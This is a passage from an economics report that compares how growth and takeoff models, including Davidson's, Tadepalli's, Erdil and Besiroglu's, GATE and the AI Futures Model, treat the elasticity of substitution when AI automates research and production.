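Jones and Tonetti model all research as a single process. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, model several research sectors, where progress in one can speed up research in others. For example, better software might speed up chip design, and better chips then speed up software research. They call this a technological feedback loop. They also model an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

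Links between sectors can make progress accelerate even when no sector could explode by itself. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software leads, through research, to a further 0.7 percent improvement in software and 0.4 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.7 percent in chips and 0.4 percent in software. Alone, each sector's progress fades because every round of improvement is only 70 percent as large as the previous one. If software and chips improve together, every round is 110 percent as large as the previous one, so progress accelerates.

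In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. But full automation of software research is a strong assumption. It removes the human bottleneck from the sector with the fastest progress at the start, whereas removing it takes decades in Jones and Tonetti's model.

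Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks, and conclude that these do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. A simplified one-sector case gives an idea of the speeds involved. (The calculation is not theirs.) Suppose the number of human researchers is constant, AI labor is plentiful, and the human-only share of tasks shrinks at a constant rate x. The bound on research effort then grows at x/(1 − σ), and technology eventually grows at

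r·x/(1 − σ)

With r = 1.2 and σ = 0.3, automating tasks at Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7 percent a year would allow technology to improve by about 3 percent a year. To keep software tripling every year, AI would have to take over 47 percent of the remaining human tasks annually. The required share is 60 percent at σ = 0 and 30 percent at σ = 0.61.

If x is constant, growth is exponential at a steady rate, however large x is. An explosion requires x to rise as technology improves, so that each year's automation removes a larger fraction of the remaining tasks. Varying σ from 0 to 0.61 changes the required rate by a factor of about 2.6, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the observed rate of automation.

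### Efficiency and capability in AI research

Tadepalli tries to measure that rate for AI research, holding the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. In his model, AI progress affects research through capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is the amount of research work that a unit of inference compute supplies on those tasks. If an AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as a gain in efficiency, not capability.

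As Tadepalli points out, the standard idea production function implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If AI systems are like those students, adding more of them helps only with the tasks they can do.

When σ is below one, neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough alone. Improving efficiency alone makes AI labor plentiful on some tasks, but human labor still limits the others. Improving capability alone lets AI do more tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same compute over all of them. Total research effort cannot exceed the sum of available human and AI labor.

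A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed one:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which u shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

The efficiency return is the usual r, measured for inference. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. σ appears only in the capability return, through the factor 1/(1 − σ). This factor is 1 at σ = 0, 1.4 at σ = 0.3 and 2.6 at Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, which comes from a simulation model by Epoch AI.

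For the efficiency return, Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Staff at leading laboratories grew by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, so the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The four estimates range from 0.09 log points for innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale to 1.17 for the algorithmic part of the fall in inference prices. Used alone, those two would give returns of 0.10 and 1.36.

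The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with 50 percent probability. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and that the share of working hours spent on tasks above a given length falls as a power of that length. With his estimated exponent of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.

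The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent of that growth attributed to software, because an explosion on fixed chips cannot rely on growing training compute. Software progress alone would still cut the share of research that only humans can do by 69 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's rate for the whole economy is 1.7 percent a year. This difference in rates explains much more of the gap between the two forecasts than their choices of σ do.

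Tadepalli then draws each input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of draws, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Only the capability condition holds in 37 percent of draws, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in another 7 percent. The efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80 percent of draws.

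Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning σ would remove only 2 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

With the other inputs at baseline, setting σ to its lowest possible value, 0, would not prevent an explosion. The capability return would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35 (3.45 × (1 − 0.61)), which is still above the threshold. Other plausible inputs make σ matter more. The table, an original calculation, shows the capability return when one input changes at a time.

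| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.35 | 1.92 | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, the 2019–2025 trend | 0.90 | 1.28 | 2.31 |
| Task-length exponent of 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.37 |

The exponent is especially uncertain because Tadepalli estimates it from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead gives 0.52, the value in the last row, and the capability condition then holds only if σ is above about 0.46.

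Task length may also not be the right measure of difficulty. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and METR says they differ systematically from real work in these respects. AI might still struggle to choose a research agenda long after it can complete well-specified projects of the same length. The human-only share would then shrink more slowly than the horizon suggests.

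The 2 percent figure measures only what we would learn from σ alone, with every other input still uncertain, so it leaves out cases where σ matters in combination with another input. Tadepalli also draws σ only from 0 to 0.83. If σ were one or higher, the capability condition would hold automatically, but an explosion would still require an efficiency return above one.

### Where experiments come back in

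Tadepalli's σ measures how well one research task can replace another, or how well AI labor can replace human labor. The model leaves out experimental compute, so σ does not measure how well thinking can replace experiments. Low sensitivity to σ in this model is therefore not evidence that a low elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments would be harmless.

People stop being a bottleneck on a task once AI learns to do it, but the laboratory still needs chips to carry out a training run that AI has designed. If the supply of experiments is fixed and σ between thinking and experiments is below one, research effort has a ceiling even when u reaches zero.

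If returns are as low as Tadepalli's, the share test from the section on software-only explosions implies that progress accelerates only while thinking accounts for more than 1/1.07, or 93 percent, of research effort. A fixed supply of experiments with a share of 7 percent would therefore stop the acceleration, and modelers usually give compute a much larger weight, between 0.45 and 0.67.

The upper end of Tadepalli's interval for the lower return is 2.21, which reduces the required share of thinking to 45 percent. Thinking's share would start above that threshold if compute had a weight of 0.45, and below it if the weight were 0.67. Even if AI took over every thinking task in the laboratory, progress would still slow down unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

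## How reviews of explosive growth treat bottlenecks

A shortage of experiments can stop progress from accelerating inside one laboratory, but over decades a richer economy can pay for more experiments, chips, factories and power plants. Several reviews assess whether AI could in this way make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. The reviewers reach quite different conclusions, partly because of σ but more because of how much work they expect AI and robots to take over.

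### Definitions and verdicts

Davidson's (2021) report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as gross world product, the combined output of all countries, growing by more than 30 percent a year by 2100. At that rate, the world economy would double in less than three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same rate but compare output with its highest previous level, so that a recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

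Neither Trammell and Korinek's review nor Charles Jones's 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* sets a threshold for explosive growth. In the first version of their review, Trammell and Korinek separate Type I from Type II explosions. In the September 2025 revision, they examine what happens when machines take over production, research or both. Jones compares possible futures with the 2 percent a year that US income per person has grown for 150 years.

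| Review | Substitution | What could still limit growth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI replaces labor very effectively | A few tasks that AI cannot do | Plausible but far from certain |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | σ between tasks below one, with 0.7 as a realistic value | Land, energy, slow investment, tasks left to people | About as likely as not |
| Trammell and Korinek | σ between capital and labor at most one today, above one after automation | Natural resources, research that must happen in sequence | No probability |
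| Jones | Tasks are complements; his figures fit σ = 0.3 | Weak links | Acceleration possible, but large gains come late |

The probabilities are conditional on AI first becoming very capable. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gives explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves consider it "about as likely as not" given near-complete automation, by which they mean a 33 to 66 percent chance. Elsewhere, their review gives about even odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen, as does Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review's first version. That forecast is bolder, because if explosive growth has a 50 percent chance given automation, both can have a 50 percent chance only if automation is certain.

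### Two kinds of substitution

Some of the reviews use σ for substitution between tasks, and others use it for substitution between capital and labor. A restaurant, for example, needs both cooking and cleaning, and no amount of cooking makes up for a dirty kitchen. The two tasks are complements, but robots that can do both are perfect substitutes for staff. So σ between tasks can stay below one permanently, even as σ between capital and labor rises far above one.

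Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Davidson starts his main argument from a similar premise. He argues that for most of history, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. AI workers could restore the loop, because an economy can spend its output on building more of them.

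Both reviews therefore derive explosive growth from the assumption that capital can easily substitute for labor. A reader can agree with Jones that tasks are complements and still accept the reviews' conclusion, as long as AI eventually does every task. Trammell and Korinek expect this to happen if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, because growth would raise wages until the machines were cheaper than people.

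One of Davidson's arguments doesn't depend on substitution. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He argues that even someone who trusts no growth model should not rule out another tenfold increase. But the economists in a survey he cites all thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year through 2100. Davidson points out that the survey gave them no information about advanced AI or the longer history.

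### Why automating production matters more than automating research

The table shows which of Trammell and Korinek's scenarios change when an elasticity crosses one. As before, r is the returns to research.

| Inputs | σ below one | σ above one |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor in production | Growth depends on making workers more productive | Capital drives growth, and the growth rate rises without limit if technology keeps improving |
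| Capital and labor in research only | Technology grows at r times the rate of population growth | Technology grows at r/(1 − r) times that rate if r < 1, with a singularity if r > 1 |
| Capital and labor in both | Growth depends on population | A singularity for any positive r |
| Natural resources and all other inputs, after full automation | Output eventually grows only as fast as technology that saves resources | Resources do not hold growth back |

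If only research is automated, growth feeds back solely through the output that funds more research. If r is a third, roughly the estimate for the US economy, each round of this loop is a third as large as the previous one, and all the rounds together multiply growth by 1.5. With population growing at 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Automated production has a much stronger feedback loop, because machines can build more machines without more workers. Trammell and Korinek include land and other natural resources in fixed supply, with σ = 1 between them and everything else. If resources account for 5 percent of income, automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent and multiplies the growth rate by about 13, so growth of 2 percent a year would become roughly 27 percent. With a resource share of 10 percent, growth would be about half that.

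The case for research is stronger in the short run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, as many as there are human researchers today. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. A sudden increase on this scale could bring years of fast progress, even if growth later settled near its old rate. During those years, researchers might also work out how to automate production.

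They also give reasons why r might be higher for AI. Laboratories could run many copies of their best system, whereas human research has expanded by hiring people of lower average ability. One study they cite estimates r at about 0.6 after correcting for this drop in ability. At that value, technology would grow 1.5 times as fast as the population, rather than half as fast. For software and semiconductors, r may be above one, in which case research alone could produce explosive growth.

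None of these equations includes σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Trammell and Korinek write research effort as a power of capital, which could be chips that run AI researchers or laboratories that test their ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu measure research effort by investment. In both cases, thinking and experiments can grow together, so neither becomes scarce.

Trammell and Korinek return to experiments in their discussion, suggesting that research may need information from real economic activity, such as what people learn on the job, and that this information may be a complement to thinking. Research would then grow with the economy instead of with computing power. They also consider that research may depend on experiments that must be done in sequence, which would limit the growth rate however many researchers worked in parallel. Both possibilities weaken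 the case that automating research alone would produce explosive growth, but not the case that automating production would.

### Land, energy and slow investment

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks. The case for explosive growth assumes that investment can expand every important input. If land or energy is important but investment cannot expand it, growth might slow before reaching 30 percent. Physical capital could cause the same problem if factories and power plants take too long to build.

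They begin with the condition derived earlier for an economy whose output pays for research:

r + d > 1

Here d replaces capital's exponent α. It is the percentage rise in output when all the inputs that investment can expand rise by 1 percent. As before, with r at 0.32, growth accelerates only if d is above 0.68. If each input's share of income matches its contribution to output, the acceleration would stop only if inputs in fixed supply accounted for about a third of income. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share below 5 percent and say it is not noticeably rising.

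Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate how often new bottlenecks appear. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since agriculture began, and one bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by one more order of magnitude. Because one past case is very little evidence for a frequency, they also look at specific inputs.

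They calculate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. For land, they assume that resource use rises in proportion to output, with no gains in efficiency, which is the most pessimistic assumption about substitution (σ = 0). Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so even under this assumption output could rise 67-fold, equal to 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

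This shows that there is enough room, but not that people could use it quickly. Building on every habitable square kilometer would also leave no farmland. Erdil and Besiroglu address speed by pointing to China, where growth reached about 10 percent a year over long periods and 15 percent in single years. The world would need to grow at twice that peak rate, with AI helping to build. They find this believable, but it is the least certain step in their reply, because China was copying technology and factories that already existed elsewhere.

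They think a production bottleneck is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10 to 33 percent. Their estimate is below the historical 40 percent partly because returns to scale today seem to be well above 0.68, and partly because replacing human workers with AI could produce a period of very fast growth anyway.

But returns to scale can change. If σ between fixed resources and other inputs is below one, the resources' share of income rises as the other inputs become plentiful. The table, calculated for this report, shows when that share would rise from 5 percent to 32 percent, the point at which acceleration would end.

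| σ between fixed resources and other inputs | Growth of other inputs by then | Growth of output by then, without better technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 0.71 | 240-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.83 | 57,000-fold | 11,000-fold |

At σ = 0.33, acceleration might end after a few years of explosive growth, or before growth reached 30 percent. At σ = 0.71, it could last for decades. Better technology and newly usable land or energy would postpone the end of acceleration in every row. Trammell and Korinek add that studies often find that σ between energy and other inputs is well below one over short periods but higher over longer ones. An economy expanding very fast would have little time to adapt, so the low short-run values may be more relevant.

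### A critique of the growth models

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) criticizes both Davidson's work and the work of Erdil and Besiroglu, mainly over returns to scale. It first criticizes the model in which output is proportional to capital. Growth in that model continues forever, but it would stop if returns to capital were slightly lower and explode if they were slightly higher. The foundation therefore regards explosive growth as a trivial result of a fragile assumption.

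This criticism is fair for the model with constant technology but less convincing against the condition r + d > 1, which a wide range of values satisfies. If d is 0.95, any r above 0.05 is enough. The foundation replies that r would fall toward zero as AI researchers multiplied, and cites evidence that research productivity halves every 13 years. But the estimate of 0.32 comes from the same study and already includes that decline, so the critique holds only if r falls for some further reason.

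Its second, more serious objection is that gains from scale in one company or city may not add up to gains for the whole economy. A growing city may take talented people from other regions. New ideas about making pizza may also do little to improve hamburgers, so a larger research workforce could be spread over more products without raising overall growth. But this objection concerns the link between research effort and technology, and automated production could speed up growth even if that link were weak.

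σ enters only in the third objection, about consumption. As machines make most goods cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever still needs human labor. The foundation gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earn far more than baristas in India although machines can already pour coffee. If customers keep wanting human service, and cheap goods are a poor substitute for it, human labor limits growth. Erdil and Besiroglu had already considered this objection and judged it very unlikely to block explosive growth, because they expect people to insist on human work for only 5 to 10 percent of tasks.

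The foundation cannot imagine growth of 30 percent "on a sustained basis", but it expects a temporary and potentially dramatic acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires only one year above 30 percent, so the two positions are closer than they look. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report and found it balanced. Jones objects that regulation could slow growth, which is again about which tasks AI will be allowed to do.

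### Tasks that stay with people

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how much output would rise if AI did most tasks but not all. They apply the bound from the previous section to the whole economy, with unlimited AI work on all but a share u of tasks:

(1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

With 10 percent of tasks left to automate, output rises 32-fold at σ = 0.33 and about 3,200-fold at σ = 0.71. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that assuming "unlimited" AI input exaggerates the gain. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

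Jones's figures are far smaller. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports that replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19 percent. This matches Jones and Tonetti's result for σ = 0.3, although the post describes cognitive labor as half of economic inputs rather than half of labor income. At σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor gives for the revised model, the gain would be 11 percent. Jones also says in the May slides that infinite software would make people 2 percent richer, which requires σ = 0.5.

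The next table, also an original calculation, shows why the two reviews get such different numbers. "Fixed" means workers and capital stay at their old tasks, and "moved" means they all shift to the tasks AI cannot do.

| Share of the economy AI cannot do | σ = 0.3, fixed | σ = 0.3, moved | σ = 0.71, fixed | σ = 0.71, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 1.19 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 320 | 3,200 |
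| 1% | 7.2 | 720 | 100,000 | 10 million |

Jones's 19 percent is in the first cell, and Erdil and Besiroglu's 3,200-fold increase is in the last column. If AI can do only cognitive work, the gain is modest by their standards at either value of σ. If 10 percent of the economy remains unautomated and inputs can move, even σ = 0.3 allows a 27-fold increase, enough for about 12 years of growth at 30 percent. The two calculations mostly address different questions, since Jones assumes that AI automates cognitive work, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume that it automates nearly everything.

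Researchers still disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu call one third conservative, while Jones's figures imply a lower value. Erdil and Besiroglu rely partly on a study that found elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labor in the US economy. That range is probably too high for σ, which measures substitution between tasks. When machines get cheaper, companies can use them for tasks that people used to do, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labor even if no task can replace another. But Jones and Tonetti assume their value of 0.3, so neither side has measured the elasticity between tasks.

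A σ of 0.7 can also support opposite conclusions about how much bottlenecks matter. Erdil and Besiroglu, both at Epoch AI, use it to argue that bottlenecks in the wider economy are weak. Epoch AI later used it to argue that an explosion in software alone would soon end. The two arguments are compatible because workers in the wider economy can move into the few tasks that remain, while the supply of research compute is fixed in the software case.

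Low substitution also strengthens several of the nine objections at once. Regulation, unreliable AI and a preference for human service could each leave some tasks to people, and those tasks hold back growth more when σ is small. Erdil and Besiroglu rate five objections as unlikely to block explosive growth and four as very unlikely. If the objections were independent, the midpoints of the probability ranges behind those ratings would imply only a 24 percent chance that none succeeded. They put the chance at about even because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together, partly because several depend on σ. Their overall estimate therefore depends on σ more than their answers to individual objections suggest.

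Whether growth is explosive also depends on how quickly the gains arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu say that leaving 25 percent of tasks to people at σ = 0.33 could plausibly block explosive growth, but also that the resulting eightfold gain would be explosive if it arrived within a decade. That gain amounts to growth of 30 percent a year if spread over eight years and about 7 percent a year if spread over thirty.

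Erdil and Besiroglu expect the gains to be concentrated near the end of automation. Suppose AI takes over 1 percent of today's tasks every year and supplies unlimited labor for them. By the formula above, if σ is 0.71, growth passes 30 percent when about 14 percent of tasks remain. If σ is 0.33, it does so when about 6 percent remain. A lower σ delays the explosion but prevents it only if people keep the last few percent of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, by contrast, firms automate a small fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the last ones take much longer to automate.

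Jones agrees that growth could explode, "but slowly". His fast scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, is hard to reconcile with the blog post's claim that the effects will be modest for a decade or two. Trammell and Korinek report that Nordhaus's tests, extended to 2025, still show no sign of an approaching explosion. But if growth depends on automating the last few tasks, economic data would show little sign of an explosion until late in the process.

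## The parameter in takeoff simulation models

Forecasts that put dates on AI takeoff usually come from simulations, which turn growth equations like those above into year-by-year paths. Every simulation has to combine its inputs, so it implies some degree of substitutability between them even if its author never chose a value for σ. In some models σ measures substitutability between tasks in the whole economy, and in others between capital and labor, or between coding and experiments inside an AI laboratory. The same value can therefore have very different effects in different models.

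### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. Takeoff lasts roughly as long as effective compute takes to grow from the amount needed to train the first AI to the amount needed to train the second. Davidson's best guess is that this is a 10,000-fold increase, with a plausible range from tenfold to 100-million-fold. How fast effective compute grows depends on spending on training, better chips and better software.

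Substitution affects the speed. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical summary, lists three CES functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labor and the effective compute that runs AI workers. In simplified form, with M for all cognitive work by people and AI,

output = B·[a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

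The summary gives no values for ρ, though users can enter their own in an online version of the model. Tadepalli reports that three calibrated models, including this one, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. Davidson says in the long version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, that unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold if capital and technology stayed fixed. In the simplified equation the ceiling is a^(1/ρ), so a fourfold ceiling implies σ = 0.57 if capital starts with a weight of 0.35 and σ = 0.67 if it starts with a weight of 0.5, both within the range Tadepalli reports. Davidson chose parameters that make physical infrastructure a much tighter limit on GDP than on research, so the fourfold ceiling does not apply to the two research functions.

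A low ceiling on GDP has little direct effect on his main forecast, which is about AI capabilities rather than economic output. With a = 0.4, the simplified equation implies that going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI workers would raise GDP by only about a fifth, but it would still be a huge increase in the thinking available for research.

Davidson's intermediate results limit how much σ could matter.

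| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple model, no AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Full model, median over uncertain inputs | 3 years |

Automation cuts the best-guess forecast for takeoff from about twelve years to five. The CES functions make this reduction smaller than Cobb-Douglas functions would, because tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. But even a very low σ could at most cancel the reduction, which would return the forecast to about twelve years.

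The median in the last row comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The 10th and 90th percentiles from that analysis are 0.8 and 12.5 years. The Monte Carlo median in the summary is slightly longer, at 3.6 years. Neither distribution isolates the effect of σ, because all the inputs vary at the same time.

Davidson stresses a different input, the difficulty of developing human-level AI. If developing it is easy, the distance is shorter, and laboratories can cover much of it quickly by giving their largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. Returns to research also matter. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* examines the parallelization penalty, the model's version of λ. With the penalty at 0.7, human-level AI arrives in 2027 under aggressive settings for the other inputs and in 2040 under best-guess settings.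 Under conservative settings, moving the penalty between 0.7 and 0.1 shifts the date even more.

### Experiments hidden in the returns to research

Davidson also asks whether software progress could explode on a fixed stock of chips, and here he accounts for experiments without using σ. He starts with a rough guess of r = 3. Past software progress happened while compute for experiments was growing exponentially, so some of that progress may have depended on the extra compute. If only half of it would have happened with fixed compute, an estimate of r = 2.9 should be 1.45. Overall, he lowers r from 3 to 2.

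The adjustment reduces his probability of a software explosion from 85 to 70 percent. He then lowers it to 65 percent because some new algorithms may help only at larger scales. He also expects a shorter explosion, with software improving 100- to 1,000-fold before its doublings begin to slow down, instead of the roughly 100,000-fold he would expect without the bottlenecks.

Davidson's reasoning depends on how many experiments each doubling of efficiency requires. If the number is constant, each doubling halves the total compute needed for experiments, because each experiment then takes half as much. If the number doubles each time, the total stays the same. A fixed stock of chips becomes a tighter constraint only if the number more than doubles. He thinks this is unlikely for pure efficiency gains, but more likely when researchers are also making AI more capable, because experiments on more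 capable models may need more compute.

Lowering r only partly reproduces the effect of a low σ. With r = 2 and φ below one, the basic equations still give a singularity, so Davidson has to shorten the explosion by a separate judgment. A CES function with a low σ would both lower the effective r and shorten the explosion. In the share test from the section on software-only explosions, labor's share of research effort multiplies r, so lowering r from 3 to 2 corresponds to an initial labor share of two thirds. Acceleration ends when the share falls to one third, after a 100-fold improvement if σ = 0.77 and a 1,000-fold improvement if σ = 0.83.

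So Davidson's informal adjustments behave roughly like a σ of about 0.8. (This is an original calculation, and it slightly understates σ, because he expected diminishing returns to end the explosion eventually even with plenty of experiments.)

Returns to research have a larger effect than the bottlenecks in his framework. Davidson also considers a very simple model in which r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, which he puts about 12 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 2, the explosion lasts for six orders of magnitude. The same rule gives two orders of magnitude for a starting value of 1.2 and nine for a starting value of 4. The difference between those two results is seven orders of magnitude, more than twice the two or three that he subtracts for both bottlenecks.

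### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE simulates the world economy as AI automates its labor. In the technical paper *GATE* (2025), σ joins labor tasks. People and AI workers are perfect substitutes within any task that AI can do, and a CES function combines the tasks into total labor input, M. If m_i is the work done on task i, then

M = [average of m_i^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

The default is ρ = −0.65 (σ = 0.61), and users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2 (σ from 0.17 to 0.83). This confirms both figures that Tadepalli takes from GATE. Epoch AI does not allow positive values of ρ, so users can change how severe the bottleneck is but cannot remove it.

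Total labor input then combines with capital in a Cobb-Douglas function, with these default exponents:

Y = B·M^0.65·K^0.35

Since σ is one here, doubling M always raises output by 57 percent, however scarce capital has become. GATE and Davidson's model therefore give opposite results for unlimited cognitive labor, even though both use a σ of around 0.6. In Davidson's model, this σ is between thinking and physical capital, and GDP rises fourfold and stops. In GATE, it is between labor tasks, and once AI can do every task, a thousandfold increase in labor raises output about 90-fold on the same capital stock, and output has no ceiling.

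Epoch AI acknowledges in its launch post for *GATE* (2025) that the model lets disembodied AI replace human labor in every task, even though many tasks would also require robots or other equipment.

While people are still needed for some tasks, σ has a very strong effect on GATE's output. The table, calculated for this report, shows the highest possible output relative to an economy without AI. It assumes that the capital stock is fixed, AI workers are unlimited, and people move to the tasks that still need them.

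| Tasks AI cannot yet do | σ = 0.17 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 45 | 7,900 |
| 1% | 36 | 2,000 | 63 million |

Simulated economies stay well below the larger of these limits because AI workers require chips. The launch post says that automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year, despite the bottlenecks between tasks. It does not test how this result changes with ρ, and leaves robustness to a later paper.

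Users can run such a test themselves, but Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the program's solutions are unreliable in some parameter ranges. It suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result holds. Some extreme values produce only an error message.

GATE has no separate σ for thinking and experiments. Its input to software research is money. If S is software efficiency and I is annual spending on software research, the growth rate of S is proportional to

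S^(−0.32)·I^0.14

Epoch AI gets the exponent of 0.14 by multiplying an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of more researchers by 0.35, which converts spending into research labor. Spending ten times as much therefore speeds up software progress by only 38 percent. A user who believes that experiments are scarce can lower the exponent further, but cannot make experiments become scarcer as thinking gets cheaper.

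Research spending also comes out of total output, which is given by the Cobb-Douglas function above. In effect, GATE uses the same mix of labor and equipment for research as for everything else, with σ equal to one between them. AI workers speed up research only by raising total output, which leaves more to spend on it. GATE also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level (the paper's explanatory text says 100,000). It is therefore a model of economic growth during automation and cannot show whether software progress would become explosive inside a laboratory.

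### Models with a single research input

Eth and Davidson (2025) and Davidson and Houlden (2025) study that software explosion directly. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and ask whether the returns are high enough for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli describes both papers as using the standard idea production function, in which research effort is a single quantity, so there is no σ for users to vary in a sensitivity test.

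The results therefore depend on r. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4, so almost the whole range is above the threshold for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's central value is 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought treated the compute bottleneck separately, in the article on substitution discussed earlier.

If a modeler estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, they attribute to the staff any progress that came from growing research compute. That contribution is present in the data but would disappear in a software explosion.

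The size of the error depends on how fast each input grew. Suppose research staff grew 2.4-fold a year (the rate Tadepalli uses), research compute grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with training compute, and labor's share of research effort was 0.55. The return that applies when compute is fixed would then be 41 percent of the estimate. Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 would fall to 0.5, and Eth and Davidson's upper value of 4 to about 1.6.

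If the modeler had also counted compute as an input, the correction would be smaller, to 55 percent instead of 41 percent. If σ is below one, either correction grows over time because labor's share keeps falling. Leaving out σ is therefore harmless only if thinking can easily replace experiments, or if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs at the same rate as it adds thinkers.

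### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that made its first timelines and takeoff models for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Tadepalli lists the group's 2025 work with the single-input models. The group's later model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), is more detailed, with separate terms for coding labor, experiments and the judgment needed to choose good experiments.

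This December 2025 version contains two elasticities. The first joins coding tasks. As in GATE, human and AI labor add together within a task, and a CES function combines the tasks. The default is ρ = −2, which gives σ = 0.33. The second joins coding labor, L, with experiment compute, C, to produce what the project calls experiment throughput:

X = [γ·(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − γ)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here the project's median estimate is ρ = −0.155, or σ = 0.87. Among the elasticities in these simulators, this one is closest to the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Users can change the model's inputs in the project's interactive version.

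The exponents inside the brackets affect what σ means. They represent diminishing returns to each input, so four times as many coders working in parallel count as only twice as much coding labor. The elasticity between the two inputs after this adjustment is 0.87. Between unadjusted coding labor and compute, it is 0.91 to 0.93, depending on their mix. Comparing 0.87 with a value from a model without these exponents therefore overstates how strongly the inputs complement each other.

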